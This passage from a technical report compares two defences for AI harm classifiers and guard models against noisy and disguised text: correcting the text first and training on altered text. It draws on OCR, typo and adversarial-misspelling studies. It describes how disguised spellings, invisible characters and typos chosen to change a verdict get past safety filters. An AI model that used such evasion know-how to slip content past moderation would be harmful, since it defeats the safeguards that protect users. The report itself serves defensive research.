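| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.158 | 0.211 |

The prompts were in ordinary spelling, so this comparison measures whether the alterations helped with an unfamiliar style of prompt, not with noise. The difference of 0.010 for HerBERT could easily be due to chance, because the test set had only four vulgar prompts.

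Baszta's developers also used R-Drop, a relative of stability training. R-Drop runs the same text through the classifier twice, randomly switching off different artificial neurons each time, and penalizes differences between the two outputs. Removing it lowered macro F1 on the harmful prompts by 2.0 points. Because the text is identical in both runs, R-Drop doesn't directly teach the classifier to ignore misspellings.

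In the canonicalization test described earlier, the three kinds of change that Baszta had been trained on altered an average of 5.1% of its decisions before any correction. Two kinds it hadn't been trained on, inserted spaces and repeated letters, altered 12.3%. The gap is consistent with training that protected Baszta only against familiar noise, but the unfamiliar changes may also be harder to handle. Testing a version trained without altered text would settle the question, but the developers didn't include one.

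### Two remedies for typing errors

David and colleagues give a clearer before-and-after comparison. Their probe reads a language model's activations at the end of the user's message, where a few nearby typing errors can change its classification. To train a more robust version, they made one to four random edits near the end of every training prompt: a typing error in the last word, a capital typed too early, a final full stop added or removed, or other wrong final punctuation. The test used a fixed set of edits that also included a typing error earlier in the message.

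The other remedy adds a fixed, neutral passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reads the activations at its end. The system then discards the passage so that it doesn't affect the chatbot's answer. The table shows the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Clean prompts | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on edited prompts | 97.5% | 93.8% |
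| Reading after an added passage | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Training on edited prompts recovered about 70% of the lost detection without reducing performance on clean text. The filter remained somewhat vulnerable even to single edits from the training set. For example, replacing a final full stop with a slash lowered detection to 93.8%, as much as the whole set of test edits did.

To train on edited prompts, developers have to predict which edits users will make and how often. The added passage depends less on such predictions because it relies on a pattern that different edits share. Their effects on the activations fade over the next few tokens. Replacing a final question mark with a slash disturbed the activations more than twice as much as replacing it with a full stop, but both disturbances faded at nearly the same relative rate. The developers trained this probe without any edited prompts.

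The passage has to come after the message, in a separate block of the conversation. When David and colleagues put it inside the user's message, the remaining disturbance was about twice as large. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the system processed 32 requests together.

Neither remedy solves the larger problem of unfamiliar material. On datasets left out of the probe's training, the added passage raised detection on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%. The typing edits lowered detection by 4.5 points with the passage and by 3.5 points without it. The passage still gave better detection overall, but it no longer reduced the loss from noise.

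The 98.7% figure also applies to edits near the end of a message. Typing errors in every second word damage much of the information that later activations depend on, so moving the reading point would probably help less with such errors.

### Guard models trained on altered text

Guard model developers now use these methods, although it is often hard to tell from their published results how much the training noise contributes. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model whose training data includes random character changes, typing errors, digits in place of letters, and paraphrases. The developers added these to make the model less sensitive to superficial differences in wording and spelling.

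*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* applies eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless training texts. Its developers tested it and other guards on Russian requests in their original and altered forms.

| Guard model | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6 billion parameters) | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
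| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6 billion) | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered requests, but it had also missed the fewest original ones. Altering the text raised its miss rate by 8 percentage points, about as much as Qwen3Guard's, and raised its false alarms more than sixfold. Its developers built the test set and used it to make decisions during development, which may have favoured their model. The guards differ in much more than training noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that noise.

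Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that the type of classifier can matter a great deal. They altered both malicious and harmless prompts with digits, typing errors and invisible characters. On the altered prompts, a classifier based on weighted counts of words or short character sequences scored more than 26 F1 points higher than a version of Google's Gemma 2 that they had trained to detect malicious prompts. On the original prompts, the two scored within about a point of each other. The gap doesn't measure the value of training on noisy text, because the two classifiers also read text in different ways.

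The byte-level version of Perspective and the Bangla filter trained on both scripts, described earlier, give more direct evidence that such training works. But in both cases the same kind of program produced the training and test texts, so the results show how well training can work when the developer knows what kind of noise to expect.

### When the noise in use is different

A classifier trained on one kind of noise sometimes becomes robust only to that kind. *NAT* cites a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk in which translation systems became robust to the noise in their training data but got worse on other kinds. But Namysl and colleagues found that training on uniform random errors also helped with OCR errors and human misspellings. A later translation study by Karpukhin and colleagues, also cited in *NAT*, found that training on random character edits helped with misspellings from Wikipedia's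 edit history.

Broad random noise may transfer better because a classifier can't memorise it. If training always turns "doctor" into "doctro", the classifier can learn "doctro" as another word. If the errors differ every time, it has to rely more on the remaining letters and the context. But random edits rarely produce sound-alike spellings or put spaces between all the letters of a word, so training on them does little to prepare the classifier for these disguises.

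The tokenizer adds to the difficulty. Kurita and colleagues point out that swapping two letters changes how the tokenizer splits a word, and the change differs from word to word, so there may be no general pattern for the classifier to learn.

Training on imitated OCR errors can still help a model handle typing errors. In the 2021 study, training on errors generated by the neural network raised the name finder's F1 on human misspellings from 88.8 to 90.9. Uniform random errors raised it to 90.8, so the more realistic errors had almost no advantage. For a filter that receives text from many sources, a varied mixture of simple errors is probably a better starting point than an exact imitation of one source's errors.

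### When the label no longer holds

Data augmentation relies on the original label still being correct after the text is corrupted. *NAT* sets the limit for this at a character error rate (CER) of about 20%, assuming that a reader can still work out the right label from the word and its context up to that rate. At a CER of 20%, only about 26% of six-letter words are intact if errors are independent.

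A low character error rate (CER) doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits the noisy text. Changing one letter turns "You are a rat" into "You are a cat", with a CER of only 8%. If the program keeps the label "harmful", data augmentation trains the filter to flag a harmless sentence. Stability training has much the same effect because it pushes the filter's outputs for the two sentences closer together. A few such examples may not matter in a large training set, but short comments are especially prone to this problem because a single word often determines their label.

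A filter should be uncertain about a nearly illegible page, like the worst of Bourne's periodicals, but stability training would push it to be as confident as it was about a clean copy of the same page. A developer could avoid this by leaving illegible copies out of training and sending illegible pages to a person or a better OCR program.

### When misspelling becomes a sign of harm

Adding noise only to harmful training examples can teach the classifier to treat misspellings as evidence of harm. Suppose the harmless texts contain no errors and a developer adds misspellings to half of the harmful ones. Every misspelled text in training is then harmful, so the classifier can lower its loss by relying on misspellings.

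Suppose the filter receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and 10% of each group contain misspellings. A filter that flagged every misspelled message would catch 10 harmful messages and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones. A test set with noise only in its harmful texts would not reveal these false positives and might even show an improvement.

Kurita and colleagues' training may have had a milder form of this fault. Their program altered words from a list of 50,000 associated with toxicity. Because these words are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, altered spelling was itself a clue to the label. This could explain some of the extra false alarms, although the study didn't test harmless comments containing ordinary typing errors.

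One remedy is to corrupt harmful and harmless texts equally, so that the filter can't tell them apart by spelling alone. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers did this. Where possible, they also paired each harmful text with a harmless one on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology, so that the subject alone wouldn't indicate the label either.

Even so, the model wrongly flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 1.6% of those in their original form. Typing with the wrong layout replaces nearly every letter, and people often do it by accident. The training data included both harmful and harmless requests altered this way, but that wasn't enough to prevent false alarms. The model may not have been able to read the text well enough to recognise it as harmless.

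### When disguises change

Disguised spelling is the hardest case for training on noisy text, because writers can adapt to what the filter has learned. In Meta's normalizer test, hate speech classifiers trained on examples written to fool their earlier versions still did far worse on text with invisible characters.

Developers can add each new disguise to the training data, but only after someone has noticed it. They also have to keep the older disguises in the data and check that false alarms haven't increased. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 13% miss rate comes from a fixed set of alterations, so it doesn't measure how often the model would miss text from writers who adapt.

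A developer can better estimate how well a filter will handle unfamiliar alterations by leaving one kind out of training, testing the filter on it, and repeating this for each kind. If the filter does well only on alterations it has trained on, a new disguise will probably get past it. This test is still easier than real use because the developer already knows about every alteration in it.

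## Correct first or train on noise: which works better?

Neither remedy is always better. Older tests favour training on noise for scanned text and correction for deliberately placed typos. In a 2026 test, a detector of AI-written text worked best with both. None of the studies described here compared the two remedies on the same texts with a harm classifier, so the answer has to come from theory and tests on other tasks.

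### Averaging over possible originals

A garbled text may have several possible originals. The ideal filter would score each of them and average the scores, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

p(harm|x) = sum over all *s* of p(harm|s) × p(s|x)

Here p(s|x) is the probability that the writer intended *s*, given the observed text *x*, and p(harm|s) is the probability that *s* is harmful. A correction-first pipeline scores only the most probable original. Suppose a comment has three possible originals.

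| Possible original | Probability | Harm score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| A threat | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| An insult | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |

The products add up to 0.44, but the correction-first pipeline returns 0.02. With a threshold of 0.30, the ideal filter flags the comment and the pipeline lets it through. The pipeline can also score a comment too high. If the threat had a probability of 0.55 and harmless sentences made up the rest, the pipeline would return 0.95 instead of an average of about 0.53.

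The two results can differ by at most the total probability of the discarded originals, 0.45 here. If a corrector is rightly 99% sure of its choice, the difference is at most 0.01, so correction loses little on lightly damaged text. It can lose much more on badly damaged text. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* includes an 18th-century passage with a character error rate (CER) of 19%. In that passage, "Suday" is almost certainly "Sunday", but "Cbhh" is much harder to restore.

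Noise-aware training can approach the average without listing the possible originals. If the garbled comment appears many times in the training data, and its originals occur in the proportions above, about 44% of its copies will be labelled "harmful". With data augmentation, the classifier minimises its loss on those copies by returning 0.44. This works only if the training noise and the mix of originals resemble those in real use.

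The averaging rule also assumes that the spelling reveals nothing more about harm once the original text is known. That is reasonable for scanning errors, but it can fail for disguised spelling, because a writer's choice of spelling may itself carry meaning, as in "democRATs".

### Why a corrector cannot add information

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. It states that processing an observation can't increase the information it contains about something else. Let *H* be whether the intended text is harmful, *X* the observed text and *Z* the corrected text. If the corrector receives only *X*, then

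I(H; Z) ≤ I(H; X)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that with two classes, the best possible classifier of processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the original data. This is because a classifier of the original text could always run the corrector as its own first step.

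Correction loses information when it turns different texts into the same one. If a corrector changes the garbled comment above into its harmless reading, the result is identical to a comment that someone wrote that way. The classifier has to give both the same score, even though the garbled comment has a 44% chance of being harmful and the one written that way has a 2% chance.

The inequality doesn't apply to a corrector that receives more than the text. *Rewrite, Then Veto* cites earlier work that also gives the corrector the page image. A moderation service could give its corrector earlier messages from the conversation.

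### Why correction can still win

Real classifiers are far from ideal, especially on noisy text if they were trained only on clean text. "Tbe 1ibrary" contains enough information to identify the words, but a classifier trained on clean text may never have learned to use it. A corrector adds knowledge of the language, often learned from huge amounts of text without harm labels. Turgeman and Tirer consider it obvious that processing should help when it makes the input more like the classifier's training data.

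Their main result covers a less obvious case, in which the training data and the data in use are of the same kind. They studied points scattered around two centres in a space with *d* dimensions. The classifier estimates each centre from *N* labelled examples and assigns each new point to the nearer one. Before classification, a processing step reduces the number of dimensions to *k* without moving the centres closer together. The error rate without this step is approximately

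Q(√r / √(1 + (1 + d/(2r))/N + d/(4rN²)))

Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. *r* measures how well separated the classes are and equals the square of half the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. With processing, *k* replaces *d* in the formula. The table uses *r* = 4, *d* = 1,000 and *k* = 100.

| Labelled examples per class | Errors without processing | Errors with processing |
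|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21.0% | 5.4% |
| 2,500 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Processing helps most when labelled examples are scarce, and a system can learn to do it from unlabelled data. By analogy, correction should be most useful in languages with few harm labels, and noise-aware training should catch up as labels accumulate. But the theorem is about points in space, so it doesn't guarantee that correcting spelling will help.

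### Scanned text

The main direct comparison on OCR text comes from Namysl and colleagues (2021), whose models found names and labelled parts of speech. The team put two correctors in front of models trained on clean text: Hunspell, a widely used spelling checker, and Natas, a neural network that corrects each word without looking at its neighbours. The last column gives the results for models trained on imitated OCR errors, with no corrector. Scores are F1 for names and accuracy for parts of speech, both out of 100.

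| Task and share of words misread | No remedy | Hunspell | Natas | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, 3.5% | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Names, 16.4% | 84.7 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| Names, 22.7% | 80.5 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| Parts of speech, 5.8% | 94.3 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Parts of speech, 22.1% | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 93.7 |
| Parts of speech, 23.3% | 86.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 91.4 |

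Training on noise worked better than correcting first in every comparison. With 16.4% of words misread, it recovered about 60% of the performance lost in finding names, while the spell checker Hunspell recovered 14%. Even training on uniform random errors worked better than both correctors at finding names.

The correctors at first changed too many correct words, so the team took the unusual step of adding every word in the test texts to the correctors' dictionaries. The correctors still did worse, and Natas still had trouble with names, which are rare in ordinary text.

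Correctors have improved a lot since then, and the best ones might now win. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) found that performance on several language tasks fell roughly in proportion to the number of errors. If that held here, a corrector that removed 78% of the errors, as the best system in the 2026 competition did, would recover about 78% of the loss, which is more than noise-aware training recovered. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 without special training removed only 35% of the errors on the competition's texts, which would not be enough. The errors that remain after correction may also be concentrated in names and other important words.

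A corrector also has to match the OCR program that produced the text. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) describes a corrector trained on 6,000 pairs of clean Hindi sentences and the output of one OCR program, EasyOCR. It lowered the character error rate from 2.82% to 2.62% on clean images but raised it from 3.07% to 4.53% on low-resolution ones. It didn't help with other OCR programs' output. Noise-aware training has the same weakness, since training on imitated errors from one version of Tesseract worked no better than training on random errors when the text came from another version.

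### Typos chosen to change the verdict

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) found that correction worked much better than training on noise. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A program tried one typo after another until the classifier gave the wrong answer. It could change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier, now outdated, with different defences.

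| Defence | No typos | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The noise-trained classifiers handled the misspellings in their training data but failed when the program attacked other words. The word recogniser learned to restore each word from its first and last letters, the unordered letters in between and the rest of the sentence. This design suited the test unusually well, because the program never changed a first or last letter.

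A less accurate recogniser gave better protection than the most accurate one. The most accurate version used a second recogniser for unfamiliar words and got 6.9% of words wrong in a separate test. The other version replaced unfamiliar words with a neutral word such as "a" and got 10.6% wrong. Protection in the table was 75.0% for this version and 73.0% for the more accurate one, because replacing unfamiliar words turned many different misspellings into the same output and left the attacker fewer options.

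Replacing unfamiliar words would be risky in a harm filter. If the only insult in a short comment isn't in the recogniser's vocabulary, the recogniser will replace the insult with "a" and remove the evidence of harm.

### How much labelled data is available

Náplava and colleagues found that the better method depended on the task. They compared a context-aware neural grammar and spelling corrector with training on errors modelled on real people's writing. At the error rates typical of that writing, up to about 27% of words in Czech learners' texts, correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names. Noise-aware training worked better for translation, where the model was larger and had far more training data.

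The translation result also held on 2,223 sentences that Czech users had typed into a translation website. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by comparing it with a human one. The standard system scored 43.3 on the original sentences and 50.9 after people had corrected them by hand. On the original sentences, it scored 44.1 with the automatic corrector and 47.0 with noise-aware training. Training on noise recovered about half of the BLEU points lost to errors, and automatic correction recovered about a tenth.

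The team thinks this happens because a model with few examples struggles to learn its task and how to handle noise at the same time. This fits Turgeman and Tirer's theory, but it doesn't explain why Namysl and colleagues got the opposite result for finding names. Their correctors ignored context and had to repair OCR errors instead of human ones, so the quality of the corrector may matter as much as the choice between correcting first and training on noise.

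Correcting the text first and training on noise both slightly lowered performance on clean text. The standard models were still the best choice when the share of noisy words was below a threshold that varied by task but never exceeded about 5%.

### Comparisons on whole texts

There is less evidence on tasks that label a whole text, as harm detection does. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, trained classifiers to cope with OCR errors in handwritten texts. They left out correctors because they wanted the classifier to be robust by itself. In one of their examples, OCR software misread a Chinese sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" as a phrase meaning "jet black box". A corrector may leave such a phrase unchanged because it makes sense.

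*Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) compares classifiers trained on noisy text with classifiers trained on automatically corrected text. The classifier trained on noisy text identified genre with 78% accuracy, slightly below the result for clean text, and correction removed the difference. The study found no significant difference for sentiment. These small effects suggest that neither correcting text nor training on noise matters much when a text contains many clues to its label.

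Most of the direct comparisons are old. Sperduti and Moreo report that researchers have proposed few new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, probably because experiments with them are expensive.

### Using both remedies

*DeBERTa-ConPara*, from October 2026, provides the clearest recent comparison. It evaluates a detector of AI-written text trained with and without canonicalizing the training data, and tests each version with and without canonicalizing the input. The table shows the share of AI-written texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

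| Training data | Input unchanged | Input canonicalized |
|---|---|---|
| Includes altered texts | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Canonicalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Canonicalizing the training data removed three of the twelve kinds of altered text from it. Either canonicalization or training on noisy text made up for most of the resulting loss by itself. Using both reduced the share of missed texts to 3.4%, compared with 5.5% for canonicalization alone and 6.2% for training alone. Canonicalizing the input helped with only two kinds of change, look-alike letters and invisible spaces.

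Bitton and colleagues also recommend combining the remedies in hate speech detection, using canonicalization for simple character changes and retraining for changes that affect the wording. Canonicalization is quicker to update, because a developer who discovers a new trick can write and test a rule for it, whereas retraining requires new examples and another deployment.

Developers can also train the corrector and the classifier together. Sperduti and Moreo describe translation systems that learn to restore the clean text and translate it at the same time. A harm filter trained this way could learn to focus on the errors that affect its classifications.

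### Scoring several corrections

A system can approximate the ideal average by keeping several candidate corrections, which many correctors already generate through beam search. In the example at the start of this section, keeping the two most probable originals and rescaling their probabilities gives (0.011 + 0.285)/0.85 = 0.35. That is much closer to the ideal average of 0.44 than the 0.02 from a single correction.

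A language model could instead sample several corrections at random. If it produced each possible original with the probabilities in the example, there would be a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that five corrections were all harmless. The drawbacks are that the classifier has to run once per candidate and that a corrector's stated probabilities may be wrong. Taking the highest score instead of the average would be simpler, but it would count a far-fetched insulting reading as much as a probable one.

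### Scoring both the raw and the corrected text

Scoring both the raw and the corrected text protects against a corrector that removes an insult. The simplest rule is to flag a message if either score passes its threshold, but this can double the false alarms.

Suppose a service runs two filters on 10,000 messages, of which 9,900 are harmless, and each filter has a 1% false-positive rate. Each filter then wrongly flags 99 messages. Together they wrongly flag 198 if they never flag the same harmless message, and 99 if they always flag the same ones.

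The increase in false alarms will often be smaller than the maximum, because a good corrector leaves most clean messages unchanged. If the same classifier scores the text before and after correction, an unchanged message gets the same score both times. If the corrector changes 10% of about 10,000 harmless messages, and 1% of the changed messages are flagged only after correction, there are about 10 extra false alarms.

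Even so, catching more harmful messages doesn't prove that the combination is better. Suppose one filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages, and 45% of its flags are correct. If the pair catches 90 but raises 198 false alarms, only 31% of its flags are correct. A fairer test would lower each filter's false-positive rate to 0.5%, so that the pair raises at most 99 false alarms, about as many as the single filter, and check whether the pair still catches more than 80.

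A detector can also use the amount of correction as evidence. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that measures how heavily a text has been altered. The paper reports that this detector was much more robust than a standard detector trained on altered texts, which caught only 59.3% of texts with mixed character changes at a 1% false-positive rate. In a harm filter, however, this measurement could count against people who type badly or write in dialect.

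### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person

A service can reduce false alarms by sending a message for review when the raw and corrected texts get different verdicts. In the example above, at most 198 harmless messages would need review, about 2% of traffic. If the reviewer cleared 90% of them, about 20 false alarms would remain.

Disagreement between the two scores won't reveal every uncertain case. The garbled comment at the start of this section gets a confident score of 0.02 after correction, and a classifier that can't read the raw version may also score it low. To catch such cases, the corrector would need to report the probability of the most likely original, so that a value of only 0.55 could trigger a review. For an illegible scan, rechecking the page image may help more than further analysis of the text, because the image contains information that the OCR output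 has lost.

### Matching the remedy to the noise

Together, these results and those from earlier sections give a rough guide. "Strong" means at least two tests on harm classifiers agree. "Moderate" means there is one informative test on a harm classifier, or several consistent tests on other tasks. "Weak" means the evidence is mixed, indirect or limited to one test on another task.

| Noise | Correct first | Train on noisy text |
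|---|---|---|
| Scanning errors | Small gains with older correctors, possibly large ones with the best new ones (weak) | Recovers about half of the loss in labelling words (moderate) |
| Ordinary typing errors | Tiny gains on tweets, larger ones in grammatical analysis (weak) | Recovered about 70% of a probe's loss (moderate) |
| Typos chosen to change the verdict | Large gains in judging film reviews (weak) | Almost no gain in the same test (weak) |
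| Romanized text | Depends on resolving ambiguous words and names (weak) | Removes most of the loss if spelling habits match the training data (moderate) |
| Look-alike and invisible characters | Recovers nearly all of the loss (strong) | Works if the training data includes the same changes (moderate) |
| New kinds of disguise | Fixed rules repair few of them (moderate) | Protects poorly against unfamiliar changes (moderate) |
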